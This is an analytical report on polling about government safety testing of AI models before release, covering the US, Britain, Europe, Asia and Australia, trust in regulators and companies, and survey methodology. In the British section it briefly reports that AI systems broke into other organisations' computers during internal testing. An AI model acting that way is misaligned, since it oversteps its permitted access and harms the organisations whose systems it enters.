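The parties were level on the bill in Congress, but the youngest and oldest voters differed by 37 points. Among the youngest voters, supporters still outnumbered opponents on every proposal. On required review, 28 percent of the youngest voters preferred the voluntary version and 22 percent were unsure. The survey included only 215 people aged 18 to 34, so supporters' leads of 8 or 9 points in this group on formal review and the CAISI law could be due to chance.

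Other polls have found smaller differences in the same direction. In a May Fox News poll, 66 percent of voters under 30 and 88 percent of those 65 and over put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, a gap of 22 points, compared with 6 points between Democrats and Republicans. In a Verasight poll, 47 percent of adults under 30 and 63 percent of those 65 and over strongly supported making companies publish safety test results. The Institute for Family Studies, by contrast, reports vast majorities for vetting in every generation. Unlike the AI Policy Institute, it did not present respondents with objections to vetting, so the difference may mean that younger people are more easily swayed by such objections.

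Careless answers could also explain part of the difference, if younger members of online panels click through surveys faster. But 74 percent of the youngest group agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, so most of them probably did not answer at random.

Younger voters are more willing than older voters to rely on companies. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 35 percent of those aged 18 to 34 preferred standards set by companies to standards set by the government, compared with 15 percent of those 65 and over. A December 2025 Fox News poll found that younger voters tended to favour letting the industry monitor itself, but that voters under 30 were also more likely than older voters to want AI to develop slowly. Dislike of Trump does not explain the age gap, because 63 percent of the youngest group and 60 percent of the oldest disapproved of his performance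 as president.

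## What the answers show about trust in developers and regulators

Large majorities of Americans support government testing of AI models, although few trust the government much. Fear of AI predicts support for restricting it far better than trust in the government does, and distrust of AI companies also predicts support. No published poll appears to compare support for pre-release testing between people who trust the government and people who don't, so much of the evidence comes from questions about regulating AI in general.

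### Three explanations and what they predict

People may support testing because they trust the government to do it well. Rob DeLeo, a professor at Bentley University, describes the usual expectation that it is harder to build support for public programmes when citizens don't believe the government acts in their interest. If this applies to AI testing, people who distrust the government should mostly oppose it, and support should fall when trust falls.

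Alternatively, people may distrust companies more than they distrust the government. Someone with a low opinion of federal officials might still prefer them to a developer testing its own product. If this explanation is right, we should find that most people who trust companies more than the government oppose government testing.

Alternatively, people may want somebody to check a dangerous technology and care less about who does it. If so, support for testing should be high whatever people think of the government or AI companies, and highest among those who fear AI most.

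The table shows how much support for government testing each explanation predicts among people with different combinations of trust in developers and regulators. "Middling" means that support depends on which of the two a person distrusts more.

| Explanation | Trust government only | Trust both | Trust neither | Trust companies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People trust the government | High | High | Low | Low |
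| People distrust companies more than the government | High | Middling | Middling | Low |
| People want a check whoever runs it | High | High | High | High |

People who trust only the government should support testing under every explanation, so their answers cannot help choose between the explanations. Answers from people who trust neither the government nor developers are much more informative. More than one explanation could be true, since respondents may give the same answer for different reasons.

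### Trust in the government

Trust in the federal government is low and falling. AP-NORC (2026) and USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data, reported in September 2026 that 18 percent of adults had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about inflation and the cost of living, down from 26 percent in 2024. For information about health care, the share fell from 26 to 16 percent.

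As trust in the government fell, support for a government test of AI programs fell by only 3 points between 2024 and 2026 in the University of Maryland's surveys. The Program for Public Consultation found that support for government audits of AI programs already in use was 77 percent in 2024 and 78 percent a year later. These figures give no sign that trust and support move together, but growing worry about AI may have offset the effect of falling trust, and trust in price statistics is not the same as trust in CAISI's evaluators.

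Americans also have little confidence in politicians on AI. The Associated Press and NORC polled 2,140 adults from a probability panel on 24–28 September 2026. Labow reports that 39 percent said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. Nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in February and March had a similar result, according to The Washington Times (2026).

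In the same AP-NORC poll, however, about 80 percent of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. At least 19 percent of adults, or about half of those who trust neither party on AI, must therefore have held this view, and the true share could be much higher. Of the 67 percent who disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, at least 70 percent must have held it too.

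These people still want the government to control AI, whatever they think of the politicians in charge. But the question did not mention testing, and it is easy to call a goal important. Someone can also distrust both parties but trust a technical office such as CAISI.

An earlier survey also found strong demand for oversight and weak trust in the overseers. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,000 Americans about 13 problems that AI could cause. Respondents thought it important for companies and governments to manage all of them, but had only low to moderate trust in those institutions to do it.

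### Trust in AI companies

Most American adults (74 percent) have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In its survey on 24–27 September, 3 percent had a lot of trust in them, 21 percent some, 29 percent not so much and 45 percent none at all. The survey included 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

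In the same poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI developers to meet "independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent were opposed. At least 60 percent of adults must have both distrusted the leaders and supported the standards, which fits the idea that distrust of companies drives support for oversight.

But distrust of AI companies' leaders cannot be the only reason people want independent standards. Of the respondents, 24 percent trusted the leaders and only 14 percent did not support the standards, so at least 10 percent trusted the leaders and still supported the standards. That is at least four in ten of those who trusted the leaders. The true share is probably higher, because some of the people who did not support the standards presumably distrusted the leaders.

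The question did not specify who would write the standards or check that companies met them. A company could test its own model against an independent standard, so the 86 percent does not measure support for government testing. Another question came slightly closer. In that one, 30 percent wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", but the question did not specify who would evaluate it.

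Three quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they distrusted AI company leaders. The pollster finished its interviews two days before Trump published the White House accord, which gives those leaders much of the responsibility for safety.

People who distrust companies may distrust the government just as much. RetailWire's *Majority of Americans Believe Businesses, Gov't Aren't Doing Enough on AI Standards* takes its figures from an earlier Quinnipiac poll, in which 76 percent said businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI and 74 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate it, so at least half of respondents must have criticised both.

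Direct comparisons between companies and the government give conflicting results. In Verasight's June 2026 poll, far more people wanted the government than the companies to have the final say in safety disputes. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 30 percent chose the government and 14 percent chose Anthropic, while the rest were not familiar enough to say. Forty-three percent of respondents thought the rules that AI companies propose for themselves were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were designed mainly to protect the public.

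People trusted companies more than government in two older surveys. In Fathom's 2025 survey, more people trusted technology companies than the federal government to govern AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which Americans rated their trust in companies at 3.42 and in governments at 3.09 on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference is small but statistically significant.

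Opinion may have turned against companies since then, but the questions also differ. A person can want the government to have the final say without trusting it more, because voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, while a company that judges its own model has a financial interest in the result. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, both parties' voters thought the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned the poll, and the word "billionaires" probably made the public a more appealing choice. But someone who thinks the public should decide could see a government test as a form of public control and still distrust the officials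 who run it.

### Whom Americans would trust with oversight

In a RAND survey by Sargent and colleagues, published in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), respondents rated how important it was that the most capable AI systems be "monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". The question gave the US government and a nonprofit as examples. After weighting to match the adult population, 78 percent chose 6 or higher on the ten-point scale, including the 48 percent who chose 10. The word "responsible" made this easy to support, since people who doubt that any such entity exists could still want one.

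The researchers asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, and the most common answer was "none of the above". The other options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership and no oversight. Among people who chose one of these, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. This suggests that many Americans would rather not give sole control to any government or company.

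Sargent and colleagues also calculated how people's choices depended on how important they considered monitoring, holding constant age, sex, income and views on American and Chinese leadership in AI. They compared each choice with "none of the above". The table converts their coefficients into the change in odds for each extra point on the importance scale. For example, a coefficient of 0.111 means the odds increase by about 12 percent, since e^0.111 is about 1.12.

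| Choice | Coefficient | Change in odds per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 0.208 | +23% |
| US government | 0.111 | +12% |
| Public-private partnership | 0.023 | +2% (could be chance) |
| Private firms | −0.097 | −9% |
| No oversight | −0.314 | −27% |
| Foreign government | −0.369 | −31% |

Someone who rates the importance of monitoring at 10 instead of 5 has 1.7 times the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above". People who care most about oversight are therefore somewhat more likely to trust the government with AI, which gives some support to the explanation based on trust in government. But the same difference in rating is associated with 2.8 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership, and with a lower likelihood of choosing private firms.

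Running an AI system is also a much larger job than testing one. A respondent who wanted CAISI to examine every frontier model might still strongly oppose the government operating them.

### Whether people who distrust the government support its tests

Separate averages for trust and support usually cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose 30 percent of people trust the government and 80 percent support testing. Everyone who trusts the government might support testing, along with 71 percent of those who distrust it. Or everyone who distrusts the government might support testing, along with only a third of those who trust it. A poll would find the same two averages in both cases, even though people who trust the government are more likely than others to support testing in the first case and less likely in the second.

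A pollster needs to publish a cross-tabulation to tell these populations apart. It shows the level of support separately among people who trust the government and people who don't. A regression goes further by comparing people who differ in trust but are otherwise similar.

Neither appears to exist for pre-release testing. The nearest equivalent is the AI Policy Institute's June survey, in which most Harris voters supported the government's existing tests although hardly any of them approved of Trump, but disliking a president is not the same as distrusting government. Verasight could produce a better comparison from its existing data, because it asked the same people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more and whether the government should be able to block risky models. About 500 respondents chose the government and 240 chose Anthropic, so a difference of more than about 8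 points between the two groups' support for blocking would probably not be due to chance.

Bullock and colleagues made this kind of comparison for broader restrictions on AI, using a survey that asked 1,099 American adults how far they agreed with slowing AI development and with banning some advanced systems, including AI smarter than humans. The table shows how strongly these views were related to trust and perceived risk, first for each factor alone and then with the other factors and demographic traits held constant. Positive numbers mean more support for the restriction, and numbers further from zero mean a stronger relationship.

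| Factor | Slowing AI, on its own | Slowing AI, others constant | Banning some AI, on its own | Banning some AI, others constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in governments | −0.28 | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.10 | −0.26 | 0.06 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.46 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk from AI | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

On average, people who distrusted governments were more likely to support restrictions, which is the opposite of what the trust-in-government explanation predicts. This happens because people who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies and the technology, and to see less danger. Among people with similar views on these matters, those who trusted governments more were slightly more supportive. Trust in government therefore seems to add a little support, but people who lack it don't generally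 oppose restrictions.

Bullock and colleagues found a larger positive effect, 0.16 for slowing AI, with an index that also counted whether people thought governments had the power to regulate AI. Believing that officials can do the job may therefore matter more than trusting them. If the same is true of testing, evidence that CAISI can find dangerous flaws might increase support more than assurances about its motives.

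Support for slowing or banning AI is by far most strongly related to perceived risk, though the survey design probably exaggerated the relationship. Respondents mostly expressed both their fears and their support by agreeing with statements, so a tendency to agree regardless of content would have raised both. The survey also dates from 2023 and concerns slowing or banning AI, which goes much further than testing it.

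More recent evidence also links support for regulation to fear of AI. In their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky were more likely to agree that it needs regulation, while trust in government and trust in technology firms had no significant effect. They did not plan this analysis before collecting the data, and they combined all seven countries, so they could have missed a relationship that exists only in the United States. But with such a large sample, they would probably have detected a strong overall relationship. On average, respondents also rated proposals above the midpoint of the scale whether governments or technology firms would write the rules. Many people apparently prefer rules from a source they like less to having no rules.

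Many people who are optimistic about AI also want more oversight. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 43 percent of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 83 percent of those who expected a very negative impact.

These studies favour the explanation that people want a check on AI, but people also care who runs it. In Gallup's survey, far more people chose independent experts than the government as testers, and Navigator's respondents also put experts first. Distrust of companies helps explain why so few people would leave testing to the developers. If this explanation is right, support for government testing could survive a further fall in trust in the government, but it might shrink if AI came to seem less dangerous.

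### Whether testing would make people trust AI more

Testing could reassure people that a model is safe, or it could persuade them that AI is dangerous enough to need testing. For example, some people might first consider that a chatbot could help make a bioweapon when officials announce that they are checking for it. According to Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, a large majority of AI users support slowing AI development and say that doing so would help build trust in the models. But slowing development is different from testing models, and people don't always predict their own reactions well.

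The effect should depend on how much people trust the test. Imagine someone who thinks 20 percent of new models are dangerous. She learns that the government tests models and that a particular one has passed. She might keep her estimate at 20 percent, or she might raise it to 40 percent, reasoning that the government would not bother with tests unless the danger were greater. The table shows the probability she should then give to the model being dangerous, assuming she believes that 95 percent of safe models pass.

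| Her estimate before the result | If she thinks tests catch 75% of dangerous models | If she thinks tests catch 25% of dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 6% | 16% |
| Rises to 40% | 15% | 34% |

If a person trusts the tests, the pass reassures her even if hearing about them alarmed her, because 15 percent is still below her original 20. If she has little trust in them and hearing about them alarmed her, she ends up more worried than before, at 34 percent.

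Low trust in federal information is a bigger obstacle to reassuring people through government testing than to winning their support for it. Someone can want the government to test models but not believe its announcement that one has passed. Keeping test results secret makes this distrust worse. Having an independent laboratory confirm the results might help, especially with people who fear that officials favour some companies.

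Polls taken before and after the government acted on AI in 2026 found little change in public attitudes, though they are only a rough test of its effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both February–March and June–July. Trump signed his testing order between the two rounds, and the government restricted Anthropic's models shortly before or during the second. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by about 2 points, which the center said could easily be due to chance. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 percent, which could also be chance. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives also changed little between March and September, when it was 53 percent.

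These results suggest the new testing arrangements neither reassured nor alarmed the public much. But many people may not have heard of them, and other news about AI could have hidden an effect.

A split-sample experiment would give a clearer answer. A pollster could describe the same new model to everyone but tell each group something different about its testing. One group would read nothing about tests. Each of the others would read one result: the model passed a government test, it passed an independent test, it failed a test, or government evaluators found a serious flaw and the developer fixed it. The failed test is included because a test that people take seriously should lower their trust in a model that fails it. Everyone would then rate how much they trusted the model and how dangerous they thought AI was in general, since reading about testing could raise trust in the model but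 also make AI seem more dangerous.

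## How attitudes compare outside the United States

In the main international survey, a majority in each of the nine countries supported testing powerful AI models. The most evidence on testing before release comes from Britain, where large majorities support it, although few people trust the government to control AI and most have no opinion of the institute that tests models. Surveys elsewhere more often cover regulation in general or trust in regulators, and neither measures support for testing before release.

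### What Britons say about testing before release

Britain's AI Security Institute tests private developers' models before release but cannot make a company change or withhold one. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it has not introduced an AI bill. British pollsters, like American ones, therefore often ask whether to replace a voluntary system with a stricter one.

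In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* reports that 87 percent would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results*, 82 percent supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the institute and 71 percent supported licensing. Requiring proof of safety before release is close to licensing, so the 16-point gap in support between the two may reflect dislike of the word "licensing".

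The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and favours binding rules, polled 1,928 adults later that year. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89 percent agreed companies should hold back AI products until they are shown to be safe, "even if this slows things down". The question at least mentions a drawback, but people's tendency to agree with survey statements probably raised the figure, and "AI products and services" covers far more than frontier models.

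The Internet Watch Foundation, which fights the spread of child sexual abuse material, commissioned another poll, in which four in five UK adults wanted mandatory testing for AI-related harms before release (Figueiredo, 2026, *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*). Respondents who had child abuse images in mind may not have thought about cyberattacks.

Later in 2026, after AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked Britons what rules they wanted. Stricter government regulation of "AI testing practices" was chosen by 61 percent, and independent audits before deployment by 42 percent. "Testing" here means the companies' own experiments, so the 61 percent figure does not measure support for government testing.

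| Poll | Proposal | In favour (%) | Specifies a check before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, January 2025 | Developers must prove systems safe | 87 | Yes |
| ControlAI, January 2025 | Mandatory testing by the institute | 82 | No |
| Parker, late 2025 | No roll-out until products are proved safe | 89 | Yes |
| Parker, late 2025 | Mandatory safety testing | 82 | No |
| Figueiredo, March 2026 | Mandatory testing for AI-related harms | about 80 | Yes |
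| YouGov, 2026 | Independent audit | 42 | Yes |

The shares for the four measures YouGov reports add up to 191 percent, so respondents must have been able to choose several, as in Gallup's survey. The 42 percent figure for audits therefore does not mean that most Britons oppose them. In the other polls, respondents apparently judged each proposal separately, so they could easily support them all.

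The best British sample comes from *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The institutes surveyed 3,513 people from a probability panel in October and November 2024, and 62 percent of those invited took part. The main oversight questions were about regulation in general. Seventy-two percent said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier. People aged 18 to 44 leaned toward making companies responsible for safety, while those over 55 preferred regulators, an age gap similar to that in the United States.

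The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 88 percent of respondents in the same survey thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a product that poses a risk of serious harm. This is closer to a power to block release, but a regulator could use it after release, as with a recall. The survey is therefore strong evidence that Britons want somebody to be able to intervene, but weaker evidence about whether they want that to happen before release.

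Many of these sponsors want stricter rules, but the Tony Blair Institute, which wants Britain to adopt AI faster, found a similar preference. In June 2025, itworked with the polling firm Ipsos to survey 3,727 adults from a probability panel. Most thought the government, rather than companies, should have the main responsibility for AI safety, according to *UK Compass*, a 2026 report by the research firms Diffusion and CPS Insights.

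Britons have become more worried about AI since some of these polls were taken. Britain's Office for National Statistics found that in June 2026, 38 percent of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, up from 25 percent in August 2024.

### How the public sees the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is one of the best-known government testers among AI specialists, but the British public hardly knows it. For *UK Compass*, YouGov asked 2,911 adults between 27 November and 19 December 2025 for their opinions of various institutions. Fifty-four percent had no opinion of the institute, the highest share for any institution in the survey. Its net rating, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share, was −8. Independent regulators had the highest net rating, at +26.

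The report attributes the institute's low score more to obscurity than to hostility, but obscurity alone would pull a net rating toward zero, not below it. If 46 percent had an opinion and the net rating was −8, about 19 percent saw the institute favourably and 27 percent unfavourably. Some respondents may have been reacting to its name, which could suggest an industry body or a security agency. The comparison with "independent regulators" is also a little unfair to the institute, because that phrase is a flattering description of a whole category.

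In January 2025, 82 percent supported mandatory testing by the same institute, which seems hard to reconcile with these ratings. Most likely, people judged the job described in the question and knew little about the institute that would do it. Support for government testing in Britain is therefore not an endorsement of its record, and a badly handled test could quickly change opinions of the institute.

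### Support among people who distrust the government

*UK Compass* also asked respondents to choose between trusting leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily and giving the government powers to "investigate, audit, and halt risky AI systems". Seventy-eight percent chose government powers, 10 percent chose the companies and 11 percent were not sure. The question does not mention testing before release, but the power to halt a system is similar to the power to block one.

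In the same survey, 80 percent distrusted the government's ability to control AI. Even if everyone else supported these powers, at least 58 percent of respondents, or about 73 percent of those who distrusted the government, must have supported them too. This survey gives stronger evidence than any of the American polls that people can want a government check without much faith in the government.

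The groups in the report show the same pattern. Only 3 percent of the people it calls "Alarmed Populists" trusted the government on AI, but well over 90 percent wanted stronger laws. However, the researchers defined the groups partly by people's trust and concern, so a group with little trust and much fear was bound to emerge. A comparison by ethnicity avoids this problem. People from ethnic minorities were more likely than white Britons to trust the government on AI (31 percent versus 16 percent) but less likely to want strong regulation (79 percent versus 86 percent).

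The report's focus groups, held in April 2026 with 48 people, suggest how people reconcile these views. Chioma, a policy researcher, said only government can make rules, so people must "demand that government become capable of making the rules". The groups were too small to show how common this reasoning is. The report also advises campaigners on how to win stronger regulation, so its authors had reason to highlight such remarks.

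### Europe and Asia

The *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, gives the best comparison between countries. The polling firm Deltapoll conducted it online on 9–13 October 2023, interviewing about 1,100 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

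The share of respondents who agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure it is safe ranged from 59 percent in Japan to 76 percent in Britain and Singapore. The share who would support a government-backed institute evaluating powerful AI ranged from 51 percent in Japan to 65 percent in Italy, with 62 percent in Britain. The published descriptions of both questions mention testing but not when it would happen, whether companies could decline, or what would follow from a bad result.

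The survey took place weeks before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up its own institute, so the government had an interest in finding support. The tendency to agree with survey statements may also have been stronger in some countries than in others. Japan's lower figures could mean more opposition to testing, or more people without an opinion.

Across these countries, support for testing does not closely follow fear of AI. More people in Italy and Singapore saw benefits than risks, yet Italy had the highest support for a government-backed institute and Singapore shared the highest support for independent testing. Japan had the lowest support for both, although more people there saw risks than benefits. The American studies found that people who fear AI more are more likely to support restrictions. That pattern can hold among people within each country even if it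 does not hold when comparing the countries' averages.

Other European surveys are less specific. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Preliminary survey results* (2023) reports that Europeans and Americans overwhelmingly agreed that AI needs careful management, a statement hardly anyone would dispute. In Germany, 83 percent favoured regulating AI, according to TÜV-Verband's *Große Mehrheit fordert gesetzliche Vorgaben für sichere KI* ("Large majority calls for legal requirements for safe AI"), published before the European Union adopted its AI Act. The TÜV-Verband represents companies that inspect products and could earn money from compulsory tests.

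### Australia

The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94 percent of the 933 people in a 2025 Australian survey expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Few respondents would know that figure, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so the answer probably means that people want AI to be very safe. It does not show whether they want a regulator to certify each model as it would an airliner.

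UQ News (2026) reports that 9 in 10 Australians in the same survey supported a package of safeguards that included mandatory safety testing for frontier systems, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The combined figure does not show how many would support testing alone.

The Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) shows how much the choice of options matters. Australians surveyed on 20–28 January 2026 (dates from Calabrese, 2026, *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*) most often preferred a balanced approach that keeps people safe and allows innovation. When the pollster removed that option, 69 percent chose strict rules over minimal ones. Only 9 percent had heard of the government's planned AI Safety Institute or its national AI plan, so Australians know even less about their testing body than Britons do about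 theirs.

### Which governments people trust to regulate AI

The Pew Research Center, an American nonprofit, asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) draws on 28,333 interviews outside the United States, conducted mainly by phone or face to face between 8 January and 26 April 2025. The table gives medians across countries, using figures from Pew's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) and *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*.

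| Regulator | Trust (%) | Do not trust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55 | 32 |
| European Union | 53 | 34 |
| United States | 37 | 48 |
| China | 27 | 60 |

People's trust in their own country to regulate AI varied widely between countries. In India, 89 percent trusted their country to do so, including 71 percent who trusted it a lot. The share was around two thirds or higher in Germany, the Netherlands, Australia, Indonesia, Israel and South Africa, but 22 percent in Greece.

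None of these answers measures support for testing. An Indian who trusts the government to regulate AI may be content to let companies test their own models, and a Greek who doesn't may want a foreign or independent tester. But trust does matter for how people would receive a test result. American companies make most of the leading closed models, but a median of only 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI, so a passing result from CAISI might reassure few people abroad. European officials can also evaluate the most powerful models, and a median of 54 percent across nine EU countries trusted the EU to regulate AI.

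The Ukrainian technology news site dev.ua, citing Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, reports that 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54 percent. This ranking must come from a different survey from Pew's, where Greece was lowest with 22 percent. A country's rank depends on the question asked and which other countries are surveyed.

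The University of Melbourne and the professional services firm KPMG have also compared trust in AI across countries. *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*, in the Journal of Cyber Policy, reports their Australian results. A third of Australians trusted AI systems, more than three quarters wanted stronger regulation, and less than a third thought existing safeguards were adequate. These results are compatible with Pew's finding that most Australians trusted their country to regulate AI, since people can believe their government would regulate well and still think it has not done enough.

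### Reading answers from China

China's government already assesses public-facing AI services before launch, so a survey question about whether the government should require testing would mean something different there. Americans who say yes are asking for a new law, while Chinese respondents who say yes are approving of existing policy. Chinese respondents who say no are criticising the state to a stranger. Some who object would probably hide it, so high support could partly reflect caution.

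*Trust in artificial intelligence* (University of Queensland and KPMG, 2023) covered 17 countries, including China, but it was about trust in AI, not testing before release. Pew's survey did not include China, so the 27 percent in the table shows what people elsewhere think of Chinese regulation.

A pollster could reduce the problem with a list experiment. One random group would read four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. A second group would get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The government has too much say over which AI services people can use". If the first group agreed with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30 percent must agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has revealed their own answer. Asking a third group directly about the sensitive statement would show how many people conceal their view.

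### Whether the American objections recur

The nine-country survey gives little sign that familiarity with government product approval weakens the argument from free markets. Europeans live with many product approval rules, and Germans know TÜV companies from their car inspections, but Americans are also used to the FDA approving medicines. Italy's support for a government-backed institute was only 3 points above Britain's, a difference that could be due to chance, and most Americans supported one too. A better test would be to ask people in several countries how well they think drug or aircraft approval works, then compare their answers with their support for testing AI.

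Few Britons in the *UK Compass* survey preferred trusting companies to manage safety voluntarily, and only 2 percent strongly preferred it. The overall split of 78 to 10 against this option is almost the same as when the AI Policy Institute asked Americans to choose between safety standards and no regulation. In the British panel survey run by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), people across political orientations said laws would make them more comfortable with AI.

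In a Tech Policy Design Institute survey of more than 2,300 Australians, 70 percent said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide*). If they are right, regulation could increase demand for AI products, which would counter the economic objection to it. But people are often poor at predicting their own behaviour, and many already use AI without such rules.

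The argument about international competition takes a different form in Britain, where people worry about depending on American companies. In *UK Compass*, 69 percent said relying on American AI made Britain too dependent on foreign powers. The survey also asked how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI, using different wordings for different parts of the sample. With neutral wording, 53 percent said it was extremely or very important. The share was 63 percent when the question mentioned relying on American technology and 55 percent when it mentioned getting there before China. The two-point difference between the China wording and the neutral one could be due to chance. Parker reports that 38 percent in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll thought it important to keep up with other countries even if that meant lighter rules. A British minister who opposed testing would probably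 persuade more people by warning of falling further behind the United States than by arguing that testing might help China.

Many Britons worry about surveillance but still want the government to oversee AI companies. In *UK Compass*, 51 percent opposed a national digital identity scheme when the option to oppose it warned that the scheme would give officials and companies too much power to track people. But 78 percent wanted the government to be able to investigate, audit and halt AI systems, so at least 29 percent held both views. These respondents seem to distinguish between the state collecting data about them and the state inspecting a company.

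Distrust of the state does not fully explain fear of surveillance. Ethnic minorities in Britain trust the government on AI more than white people do, but they are also more worried about police use of facial recognition. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 57 percent of Black people and 52 percent of Asian people were concerned about it, compared with 39 percent of the public. In the nine-country survey, people named "using surveillance footage to detect crime" as one of the most useful applications of AI. People's views of surveillance seem to depend on who is watching whom and why, so a poll about digital identity or police cameras cannot show whether they would fear a government test of an AI model.
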